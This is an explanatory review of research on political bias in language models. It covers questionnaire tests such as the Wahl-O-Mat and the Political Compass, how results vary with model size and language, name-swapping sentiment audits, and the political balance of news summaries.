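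Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests are proprietary, use no human raters, consider only the American left and right, and leave terms like "balance" vague. But Anthropic has published its paired requests, so outsiders can repeat its test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* and compared the results with two measures of their own. Sentiment consistency is how evenly a model frames matching topics from the left and the right, and helpfulness consistency is how fully it answers requests about them.

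| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B after extra training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 does well on Anthropic's test but much worse on sentiment consistency. In one example, the researchers asked it to attack Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of harms that it attributed to Christianity itself, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead criticized particular laws and movements. A questionnaire would miss this difference because the model never states an opinion on either religion.

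A low sentiment consistency score means that a model frames the two sides differently, but the score does not show which side the model favours. A low helpfulness consistency score need not mean unequal treatment, because the judge rates each answer on its own and a model that is equally cautious towards both sides also scores low. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for both consistency measures, although Phan and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order with other judges.

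The last row of the table also shows how easily tuning changes political behaviour. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on only about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced framing and helpful answers, and it scored higher than every larger commercial model they tested on both measures. Instructions in the prompt were less effective. Anthropic's published instruction for even-handedness made Claude models frame the two sides more evenly, but made them less helpful by about the same amount.

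## Political questionnaires given to models of different sizes

In Rozado's ranking, the larger tuned models in a family seemed to lean further left than the smaller ones, at least when their weights were public. Other researchers have tested this with ready-made political questionnaires. Two studies from 2025 found that larger models lean further left, while two others found little or no effect of size. Almost all the comparisons are between tuned models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size in pretraining.

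### Two questionnaires and how they turn answers into scores

The Wahl-O-Mat is a website that helps German voters find out which parties share their views. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education releases a new version before each major election. Recent versions contain 38 policy statements, such as "A general speed limit should apply on all highways", which visitors can agree with, disagree with or stay neutral on. The parties give official answers to the same statements, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the visitor's. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera note that people used the 2021 version more than 21 million times.

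Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, worked out the matching rule from the website's script. They code "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2, and compute

alignment = average over all statements of ( 1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2 )

An identical answer earns one point, an answer one step away earns half a point, and an opposite answer earns nothing. Here is an invented example with four statements:

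| Statement | Party | Model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | no | neutral | 0.5 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | 1 |
| Alignment | | | 0.625 |

A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets an alignment of at least 50% with every party, and one that answers "yes" or "no" at random gets about 50%, so neutral and random answers look much alike in the scores.

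The Political Compass Test has 62 statements: 14 on the economy, 7 on the country and the world, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) scored the test with a version that programmers reverse-engineered from the website. The economic score uses the weights assigned to answers on 17 statements, and the social score uses those for the other 45. Fixed offsets (0.38 for the economic score, 2.41 for the social score) and divisors (8.0 and 19.5, respectively) keep both scores between −10 and +10.

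Each axis is 20 points long, so a single economic statement can move the economic score by about 1.2 points on average, while a social statement can move the social score by about 0.4. The economic score therefore depends much more on individual answers.

Faulborn and colleagues object that the compass is not a validated instrument. There is little documentation of who tested its statements or how, some statements have little to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"), and others are loaded. GPT-3.5 agreed with the compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but also with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, and the difference probably comes from how the statements are framed.

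Overall, the compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's leaning compared with the survey. The two ranked the 11 models in similar orders, with a Kendall correlation of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones, where 1 would mean identical orders. The compass can therefore rank models roughly, but small differences between its scores don't mean much.

### A left score for seven models

Exler and colleagues gave the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 German federal election to seven openly available tuned models. Each model answered all 38 statements in the German original and in an English translation. The prompt asked for "Yes", "Neutral" or "No", without an explanation.

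To summarise a model's politics in one number, the researchers imagined a parliament whose seats depend on how well the model aligns with each party. They counted only the five parties they treated as represented in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and gave each a position based on where it sits in the chamber. The score is the average position of the seats:

θ = ( p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + p₅n₅ ) / ( n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅ )

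Here p is a party's position, from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, and n is its number of seats. If seats are proportional to alignment, alignments can replace seat counts because the size of the parliament cancels out. The table shows the calculation for a model with alignments of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Party | Alignment | Position | Alignment × position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 0.7 | −1 | −0.70 |
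| SPD (centre-left) | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Greens (centre-left) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| AfD (far right) | 0.4 | +1 | +0.40 |
| Total | 3.0 | | −0.40 |

Dividing −0.40 by 3.0 gives −0.133, or about 13% left. In practice, a model can't score 100% left, because it would need to have no agreement with any party except Die Linke, and the parties agree with one another on many statements. Llama 3 70B, answering in English, matched Die Linke at 79% and the AfD at 25%, but scored only about 25% left.

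The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and those with 70 billion averaged 22%. The approximate scores below are based on all the alignments Exler and colleagues published, assuming that seats are proportional to alignment. They reproduce the three published averages, but individual scores may differ from the originals by about a point.

| Model | German | English | Average |
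|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| s1 32B | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from the Llama models, because Meta released a small and a large version of each generation. In both generations and both languages, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 12 points further left than the small one. By comparison, translating the statements moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average, and the Llama 3 models scored about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models.

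In English, neither the small nor the large Llama 3 model gave any neutral answers, so the larger model scored further left because it chose left-wing answers more often, not because it was more willing to take a side.

The score measures how one-sided the whole set of answers is, not how strongly a model holds any one view.

### How much the seven models can show

The rest of the pattern is weaker. Exler and colleagues write that ranking the models by score also ranks them by size. But in the table, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both score about 13%, so the ranking depends on a difference of less than a point.

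Mistral 7B accounts for much of the gap between the small and the medium-sized models. It answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, which would put any model's score near zero. Without Mistral 7B, the small models average 12%, 2 percentage points below the 32-billion-parameter models.

Both 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek R1 and s1, are reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. Debevc and colleagues found that long reasoning moved Qwen models' compass scores to the left, so reasoning could also have affected these two scores. The study doesn't include a smaller or larger version of either model. Both of the largest models are Llamas, so the 22% average comes from a single developer.

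The scores also depend on few answers. If a model switches from an answer shared by the CDU/CSU and the AfD to the one shared by the other three parties, its alignment with each party changes by 1/38, or 2.6 points, and its overall score moves about 2.5 points to the left. The difference between 9% and 22% therefore corresponds to about five answers out of 38, and the differences within the Llama families correspond to three to five.

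Exler and colleagues used only one prompt in each language, and Röttger and colleagues' tests with the compass showed that small changes in wording can alter that many answers. But such noise should push scores in both directions, and all four Llama comparisons differ in the same direction. Even if size made no difference, the two largest of seven models would take the top two places about once in 21 times.

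The percentages also depend on where each party is placed on the scale. The researchers describe the Greens as centre-left, but the Greens have a position of 0 because their seats are in the middle of the five parties. Agreeing with them therefore pulls a model towards the centre. If the Greens had the same position as the SPD, the three averages would be about 20%, 26% and 34%. The order would stay the same and the gaps would be about as large, so the placement does not create the trend, but it does make the individual percentages fairly arbitrary. On the revised scale, a model that answered "neutral" to everything would score about 10% left.

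Exler and colleagues point out that the score depends on which parties are in parliament, so it can change after an election even if the model's answers don't.

### The 2024 study that came before

In a similar earlier test, three of the same researchers (Rettenberger and colleagues) gave the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European Parliament election to five tuned models: Mistral 7B and the small and large versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. These models are now old, and the results are mainly useful for comparison with the later study.

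Llama 3 70B took the clearest positions and never answered "neutral" in either language. In German, its answers matched the Greens at 88.2% and the AfD at 21.1%. The 8-billion-parameter version matched the AfD at 30.3%, and its alignments were generally more moderate. Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so consistently in English that the Wahl-O-Mat could not produce a result for it.

Rettenberger and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to take clearer standpoints, but their results include exceptions. Llama 3 8B was never neutral in English and Mistral 7B was never neutral in German, while the much larger Llama 2 70B was mostly neutral in English. A model's generation and the language it was tested in seem to have mattered at least as much as its size.

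The two studies also found different effects of language. In 2024, most of the models were more neutral in English than in German, but in 2025 most were more neutral in German. That year, both Llama 3 models gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English.

The two studies used different statements and different prompts. Rettenberger and colleagues put the words "My opinion in one word:" at the start of the model's reply for the model to complete, while Exler and colleagues asked for the answer between two tags. If such a change can reverse which language makes a model neutral, the number of neutral answers is a poor measure of how opinionated a model is.

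### Seven models in fourteen languages

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the compass to seven tuned models from three families: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and Aya Expanse with 8 and 32 billion. Each model answered the 62 statements in 14 languages and with 11 different introductions, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". This comes to 9,548 answers per model, compared with 76 in the study by Exler and colleagues.

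In all three families, the larger models were closer to the libertarian-left corner of the map than the smaller ones. The shift was clearest in Aya Expanse, whose 8-billion-parameter model landed in several quadrants depending on the language, while its 32-billion-parameter model was in the libertarian-left quadrant in nearly every language. Llama 3.1 also shifted with size, from near the centre towards the libertarian left. English produced some of the most libertarian-left scores, especially in the larger models.

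The size of the shift is uncertain because the published prompt lists the options in only one order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Debevc and colleagues showed that always choosing the first option gives an authoritarian score, so a small model that does this could look more authoritarian than a large one.

The models also sometimes failed to give a usable answer. The paper's text describes these failures as percentages, but its table gives them as counts, and the values fit counts better. If they are counts, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to 29 of the 62 statements in Russian and 27 in Spanish, while the 70-billion-parameter model failed on 10 in Russian and almost none in Spanish. Because nearly half of the small model's answers are missing, its position in these languages can't be compared with the large model's.

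Missing answers can't explain the whole trend, because Qwen 3 also shifted left and almost always answered. The larger Aya Expanse model left more statements unanswered than the smaller one in several languages (25 versus 8 in Persian), but still moved clearly towards the libertarian left overall.

### The languages that do not follow the trend

Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian departed from the pattern. In some models they stayed near the centre as size increased, and in others they moved towards the centre or the authoritarian right. In Aya Expanse 8B, for example, Turkish answers were firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they were closer to the centre but still outside the libertarian-left cluster.

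The models may have learned these four languages less well. None is among the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports or the core languages of Qwen 3. But Aya Expanse supports Turkish, Polish and Persian, and Bulgarian followed the trend even though it is on none of the three lists. Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest that translations may differ in tone and that training text in each language may contain different cultural assumptions.

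Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, found a similar effect of language in 13 models. On the compass, the GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The researchers adapted the statements to Pakistani culture for those five languages but kept the original test for English, so some of the shift may come from the adapted statements.

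### Why more pairs of languages differ in larger models

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested whether each model's scores differed between languages. For each of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages, they compared the 11 scores in one language with the 11 in the other using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than the other. They then corrected for the large number of comparisons. The table shows how many of the 91 pairs differed significantly.

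| Model | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 49 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 43 | 33 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 28 | 36 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 53 | 44 |

The number of differing pairs rises with size, except on the social axis between Qwen 3 14B and 32B. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models develop "more finely differentiated ideological representations across languages". The increase seems to contradict their other finding, that the larger models mostly vary less between languages.

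The gap between two languages can shrink and still become statistically significant, because the test compares the gap with how much scores vary within each language. Suppose a model averages −2 in French and −3 in German. If rewording the question spreads the scores in each language over 3 points, the French and German scores overlap and the test finds no clear difference. If the scores spread over only half a point, every French score is higher than every German score, and the difference is significant even if the gap has shrunk from 1 point to 0.7.

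The results suggest that this happened often. Many pairs in the larger models have a corrected p-value of about 0.007, the value this test gives when all 11 scores in one language are above all 11 in the other. The larger models therefore seem to answer more consistently when the introduction changes, which makes small differences between languages easier to detect.

The exceptional languages add some real gaps because they stay behind while the others move left. In Llama 3.1 70B, 21 of the 31 differing pairs on the social axis include Turkish or Slovenian, as do 19 of the 25 on the economic axis. The number of differing pairs can rise because answers become steadier, because a few languages stay behind, or both. The increase doesn't show that a larger model has a more elaborate ideology in each language.

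### Studies that found little or no effect

Faulborn and colleagues found that size made little difference in two families of open tuned models. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. The models replied in free text, except under one introduction that asked for a number from 1 to 5. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are not evidence about the effect of size.

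In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of model sizes. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then translated these into seven more languages. In one scenario, the government requires everyone to do three months of community service after finishing their education. In another, security forces hold people without charge after threats against critical infrastructure. The models answered each scenario with a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

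The researchers compared the average ratings within three model families: Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and Mistral (12 to 123 billion). They found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement in any of them.

These scenarios are relevant to the compass's social axis, though they don't measure left and right. If larger models were becoming more libertarian in general, they should be less willing to endorse restrictions on rights.

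Two human raters checked a sample of 100 responses and gave the same rating to only 56% of them, though they were within one point of each other on 95%. The ratings are probably good enough to show a large trend with model size but could miss a small one.

### What might explain the disagreement

The table lists the families in which these studies compared at least two tuned models, leaving out the small 2024 study.

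| Family | Billions of parameters | How the models answered | Larger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Exler and colleagues) | 7, 70 | Fixed choice | Further left |
| Llama 3 (Exler and colleagues) | 8, 70 | Fixed choice | Further left |
| Llama 3.1 (Gurgurov and colleagues) | 8, 70 | Fixed choice | Further libertarian-left |
| Aya Expanse (Gurgurov and colleagues) | 8, 32 | Fixed choice | Further libertarian-left |
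| Qwen 3 (Gurgurov and colleagues) | 8, 14, 32 | Fixed choice | Further libertarian-left |
| Llama 2 (Faulborn and colleagues) | 7, 13 | Mostly free text | About the same |
| Falcon (Faulborn and colleagues) | 7, 40 | Mostly free text | About the same |
| Qwen 3 (Samway and colleagues) | 8, 14, 32, 235 | Free text | No pattern |
| Gemma 3 (Samway and colleagues) | 4, 12, 27 | Free text | No pattern |
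| Mistral (Samway and colleagues) | 12, 24, 123 | Free text | No pattern |

Every family showed the trend on tests that required a fixed answer, and none showed it on tests answered mostly in free text. Qwen 3 is the clearest case, because its larger models scored further left on the compass, but the same three sizes showed no pattern in the human-rights scenarios. The trend therefore can't be a general feature of these models that would appear on any political test.

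The format might matter because two models that write similarly even-handed paragraphs could still pick different options when they have to choose. Samway and colleagues found that some of the models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B in particular, responded quite differently to the same scenarios when they chose a number instead of writing a paragraph.

This explanation is uncertain, because the studies also differ in subject matter, scoring and models. Rozado's 2025 ranking, which drew partly on free writing, is evidence against it.

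The studies disagree partly because they compared different ranges of model size. In Exler and colleagues' results, Llama models shift by two to four points with each doubling in size. Llama 2 13B is slightly less than twice as large as the 7-billion-parameter model, so the expected difference between them is equivalent to one or two Wahl-O-Mat answers, which Faulborn and colleagues could easily have missed. The lack of an effect in Falcon is better evidence against a general trend, because the larger Falcon model has almost six times as many parameters as the smaller one. The Qwen 3 result is stronger evidence still, because those models span a 29-fold range.

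Another possibility is that small models have the same leaning as large ones, but their random answers pull their scores towards zero. This probably explains some of the movement away from the centre in the smallest models, such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested.

Random answering is a less convincing explanation for models with 8 billion parameters. In English, Llama 3 8B scored 13% and Llama 3 70B scored 25%, so the smaller model would have to answer about half of the statements at random to account for the gap. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in Röttger and colleagues' tests answered more consistently than that.

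Tuning may also affect the sizes in a family differently, because a developer can use different data for a small and a large model, and the same data may have a stronger effect on a larger one. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at absorbing subtle ideological patterns in their training text. They tested only tuned models, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Faulborn and colleagues tested two pretrained Llama 2 models, but those models' answers were too unreliable to distinguish between them either.

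Longer questionnaires would make small differences easier to detect. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* compares how models and parties voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. Changing five answers would move a score much less in a test of 2,701 motions than in one of 38 statements. The models were mostly on the economic centre-left and clustered tightly, but the open ones mostly had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models would vote differently.

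## Political leaning in classification and summarising tasks

Questionnaire results depend heavily on how a model has to answer, so some researchers give the model an ordinary task instead of asking for its political views. For example, they ask it whether a news sentence is favourable to the politician it mentions, then change only the politician's name. One test sentence is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". If a model labels it positive for a left-wing politician and neutral for a far-right one, the name must have caused the difference.

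Entity bias is a change in judgement caused only by the name. Because the task doesn't ask for an opinion, it is unlikely to prompt a refusal or a reply that the model has no political views. The results are also relevant to practical uses, such as monitoring press coverage or moderating political posts.

### Sentiment towards politicians in six languages

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news outlets, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. They left out sentences that could only be about one person, such as one naming the director of the International Monetary Fund, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. Seven tuned models labelled the sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic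 and Chinese, which gave nearly 25 million judgements.

To measure how much a politician's name affected the label, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels each sentence received across all the names, then averaged it over the sentences. The result is 0 if the name never changes the label, and every model scored above 0 in every language. A model that reacted to names at random would also score above 0, so this measure doesn't show political leaning. The researchers therefore also compared the average sentiment for politicians of different alignments. Overall, the models rated left, centre-left and centrist politicians more favourably than those on the right and far right.

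The gaps were wider for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 3 8B, and for Qwen 72B than for Qwen 7B. The published significance tests give some idea of what changes with size. The table counts the languages in which a model rated one group of politicians significantly higher than another at the 1% level. The Llama columns leave out Arabic because the tests for the smaller Llama model don't include it.

| Group with higher ratings | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
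|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left over far right | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Centre-right over right | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Right over far right | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The small models already favoured the left over the far right in nearly every language, so the direction of the bias doesn't depend on size. The larger models also distinguished between neighbouring groups on the right. These counts measure how reliably a model distinguishes between groups, not how far apart it places them.

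Qwen 72B was also more consistent across languages than Qwen 7B. Elbouanani and colleagues compared each politician's labels in pairs of languages and found that they overlapped more for the larger model, as measured by the Jaccard index. They suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. That explanation would also fit the Arabic results, where Llama 3 70B was negative about far-right politicians and Llama 3 8B had no significant bias against them.

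The prompt may have contributed to the leaning. It included nine solved examples, and all three negative ones were about politicians on the right, two about Angela Merkel and one about Marine Le Pen. Merkel was also in a positive example, but none of the nine was about a prominent left-wing politician. If larger models learn more from examples in a prompt, these examples could explain some of the size effect.

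### From swapped names to a bias score

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) extends the method to countries and companies and uses the probabilities of the labels instead of only the chosen label.

1. Each label gets a value, with higher values for more favourable labels. For sentiment, negative is 1, neutral is 2 and positive is 3.
2. The raw score s for a name in a sentence is the average of these values, weighted by the model's probabilities: s = 1 × P(negative) + 2 × P(neutral) + 3 × P(positive).
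3. The raw score is compared with those of all the other names in the same sentence: δ = (s − μ) / σ, where μ is the average over the names and σ is their standard deviation.
4. The values of δ are averaged over all the sentences in a task, and then over the tasks.

Suppose there are only three politicians. For one sentence, a model gives politician A probabilities of 10% negative, 60% neutral and 30% positive, for a raw score of 2.2. Politician B gets 20%, 60% and 20%, or 2.0, and politician C gets 30%, 60% and 10%, or 1.8. The average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.163, so the standardised scores are +1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C. A name can have a positive score even if the model's judgements of it are mostly negative, as long as they are more favourable than those for the average name.

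Step 3 has a side effect, which the invented models below illustrate with two sentences each.

| Invented model | Raw scores of A, B, C in sentence 1 | Raw scores of A, B, C in sentence 2 | A's bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names matter a lot | 2.20, 2.00, 1.80 | 2.20, 2.00, 1.80 | +1.22 |
| Names hardly matter | 2.02, 2.00, 1.98 | 2.02, 2.00, 1.98 | +1.22 |
| Names matter a lot, but unpredictably | 2.20, 2.00, 1.80 | 1.80, 2.00, 2.20 | 0 |

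If the standard deviation is calculated separately for each model, as the definition implies, dividing by it removes the size of a name's effect on the judgement. The score then shows how consistently a name ranks above or below the others, so a higher score in a larger model could mean only that the model ranks the names in a steadier order.

### An audit of 16 models

The audit covered 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. GPT-5.1 wrote about 12,300 sentences with a gap for the name, each meant to contain enough information to determine the correct label. Each type of name had four tasks. For politicians, these were judging sentiment, the quality of leadership, the intention behind a policy and the seriousness of an ethical lapse. Testing 16 openly available models in three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) with four prompts produced 1.9 billion data points.

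The researchers checked the artificial sentences against real ones from news articles and social media. On the political datasets, bias scores from the two kinds of text correlated at 0.59 to 0.98, with most correlations above 0.8.

Politicians on the right scored −0.052 on average, but the pattern varied by task. When models judged the intention behind a policy, far-right politicians scored −0.131, compared with 0.017 for everyone else. On leadership, they scored slightly higher than everyone else (0.017 compared with −0.003).

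Gender mattered about as much as ideology. Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019. Women made up 32% of the left-wing politicians but 12% of the far-right ones. If the gap between women's and men's averages is the same in every political group, this imbalance alone would put the left about 0.02 above the far right.

Elbouanani and colleagues compared models of different sizes by bias magnitude, the average of the scores with their signs removed. It was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data) was 0.293, which is small on the scale they use. The prompt's language made a much bigger difference, with a bias magnitude of 0.203 in English and less than 0.09 in Russian and Chinese.

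These size figures combine politicians, countries and companies, and politicians are only 41% of the names. The models strongly favoured Western industrialised countries over the Global South, so larger models might have a higher average because they rank countries more consistently by wealth. The audit therefore supports a modest link between size and entity bias in general, but it doesn't show how much of the increase is political.

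### Pretrained and tuned models in the audit

Four of the 16 models are pretrained: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion. The audit also includes a tuned version of each. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning reduces bias, but the numbers they give to support this are unreliable.

The paper reports the same averages, 0.346 for tuned models and 0.432 for pretrained models, for two different quantities. One is how much bias varies between languages, with an effect size of 0.434, and the other is the overall magnitude of bias, with an effect size of 0.086. The averages of two different quantities are very unlikely to match exactly in both groups.

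The figures probably belong to the comparison between languages. All the other bias magnitudes in that part of the paper lie between 0.07 and 0.22. Twelve of the 16 models are tuned, so an average of 0.346 for tuned models would be hard to reconcile with averages of 0.105 and 0.076 for larger and smaller models. The effect size of 0.086 is exactly the difference between 0.432 and 0.346, which suggests that someone subtracted the averages and forgot to divide by the spread. Even if 0.086 is correct, it is negligible on the researchers' scale.

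The wording is also inconsistent. The main text says that tuned models are less biased than pretrained ones, but soon afterwards describes the pretrained models as having "attenuated bias magnitudes", which would mean the opposite. The appendix supports the first claim, reporting that both pretrained Qwen 3 models deviate further from neutral than their tuned versions, while both versions of Llama 3 8B stay close to zero. For Llama 3 70B, the main text refers to a chart in which the tuned version is less biased.

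The direction of the bias therefore seems to be the same before and after tuning. The pretrained version also appears more biased in three of the four pairs, though by an unknown amount. The pretrained Llama 3 8B is close to neutral, and the pretrained Qwen 3 14B is among the most polarised models in the appendix. This would fit a bias that grows with size before tuning, but the evidence comes from descriptions of charts for two small families.

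On questionnaires, by contrast, pretrained models scored near the centre and tuned models further left. The two results are compatible if pretrained models have a leaning that their erratic questionnaire answers hide. A model that only continues text can label a sentence more easily than it can answer a questionnaire, especially when the prompt includes solved examples, as half of the audit's prompts did. Tuning may then teach the model to follow the sentence more closely and rely less on the name, which is roughly how Elbouanani and colleagues explain the reduction.

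### Summaries of balanced news

Political leaning can also affect which parts of the news a model repeats. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) studied this with 13 tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They collected 742 articles about 181 events. Each event was covered by outlets that the media-rating company AllSides rates as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning.

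In one test, the models summarised equal numbers of articles from each side, in random order. A separate program, trained to recognise political ideology in news text, then estimated how much of each summary was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A perfectly balanced summary would score 0.33 for each. The last column below is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Right minus left |
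|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.303 | 0.072 | 0.625 | +0.32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.553 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 | +0.41 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.374 | 0.062 | 0.564 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.392 | 0.068 | 0.540 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 | +0.18 |
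| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.440 | 0.082 | 0.478 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.456 | 0.055 | 0.489 | +0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 | +0.25 |

The effect of size depends on the model family. Gemma 3 moves to the right, mostly between the two smallest models. Llama 3 hardly changes, although its largest model has about 70 times as many parameters as its smallest. Qwen 2.5 starts on the left, is nearly balanced between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and moves right at 72 billion. No family moves clearly to the left as its models grow.

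The shares may be inaccurate. The ideology program was trained on articles, and it might rarely classify a short summary as centrist, whatever its content. This could explain why every model seems to underrepresent the centre. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checks would help calibrate their classifiers. Comparisons within a family are safer, because the same program classified every model's summaries, but the models' writing also changed with size. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote shorter summaries than smaller models in its family, and its summaries were the least similar in meaning to the source articles.

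The researchers also scored the summaries on five aspects of fairness, such as neutral tone and whether the summary keeps the sources' attitude to the people and organisations they mention. Medium-sized models usually did best overall. Four prompts written to reduce bias changed several of the other scores considerably, but barely affected how well summaries preserved attitudes to people and organisations.

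Qwen 2.5 72B was tested in both the 2026 name-swapping audit and the summarising study. It was among the models that favoured left-leaning politicians over right-leaning ones in the audit, but its summaries leaned right. A model's leaning in one task is therefore weak evidence of its leaning in another.

### Opinion, stereotype or knowledge

A name can change a model's judgement because the model has something like a political preference, because it associates certain kinds of names with certain traits, or because it knows what the person has done. The name-swapping scores don't separate these explanations, but some of the control experiments help to do so.

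In the sentiment study, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test with invented names that matched the real politicians' gender, birth year and country. The differences between political groups largely disappeared, the labels depended less on the name, and accuracy improved slightly in most cases, so most of the bias must come from what the models associate with real politicians. The most extreme scores also appear to reflect reputation. Adolf Hitler's average sentiment was −0.81 and John F. Kennedy's was +0.13, while no invented name fell below −0.06.

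This could explain the effect of size. A small model may not recognise a little-known member of parliament and will treat the name like any other, while a large model may know the politician's party and press coverage. The large model would then look more biased even if it had no stronger preference for either side. Researchers could test this by comparing small and large models only on politicians that both can identify, but neither name-swapping study reports such a comparison.

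Stereotypes explain some of the remaining differences. Invented female names received slightly more positive labels than male ones, and several of the invented names with the lowest scores were Russian, including three Vladimirs. In the 2026 audit, the ten politicians with the most positive scores were all women. The pairs of politicians that the models treated most alike often shared a first name, such as the Polish politicians Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Zalek, and politicians with the same ideology did not form clear groups. A model with little information about someone may be reacting mostly to the name.

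The differences between tasks also make a general bias against the far right less likely. The far right's lowest scores came from the task on policy intentions, where the labels were "public good", "populism" and "lobbying". "Populism" is scored as less favourable than "public good", but a model might choose it because journalists and political scientists often describe far-right parties as populist. A general bias should also have produced poor scores for leadership, but the far right's leadership scores were not poor.

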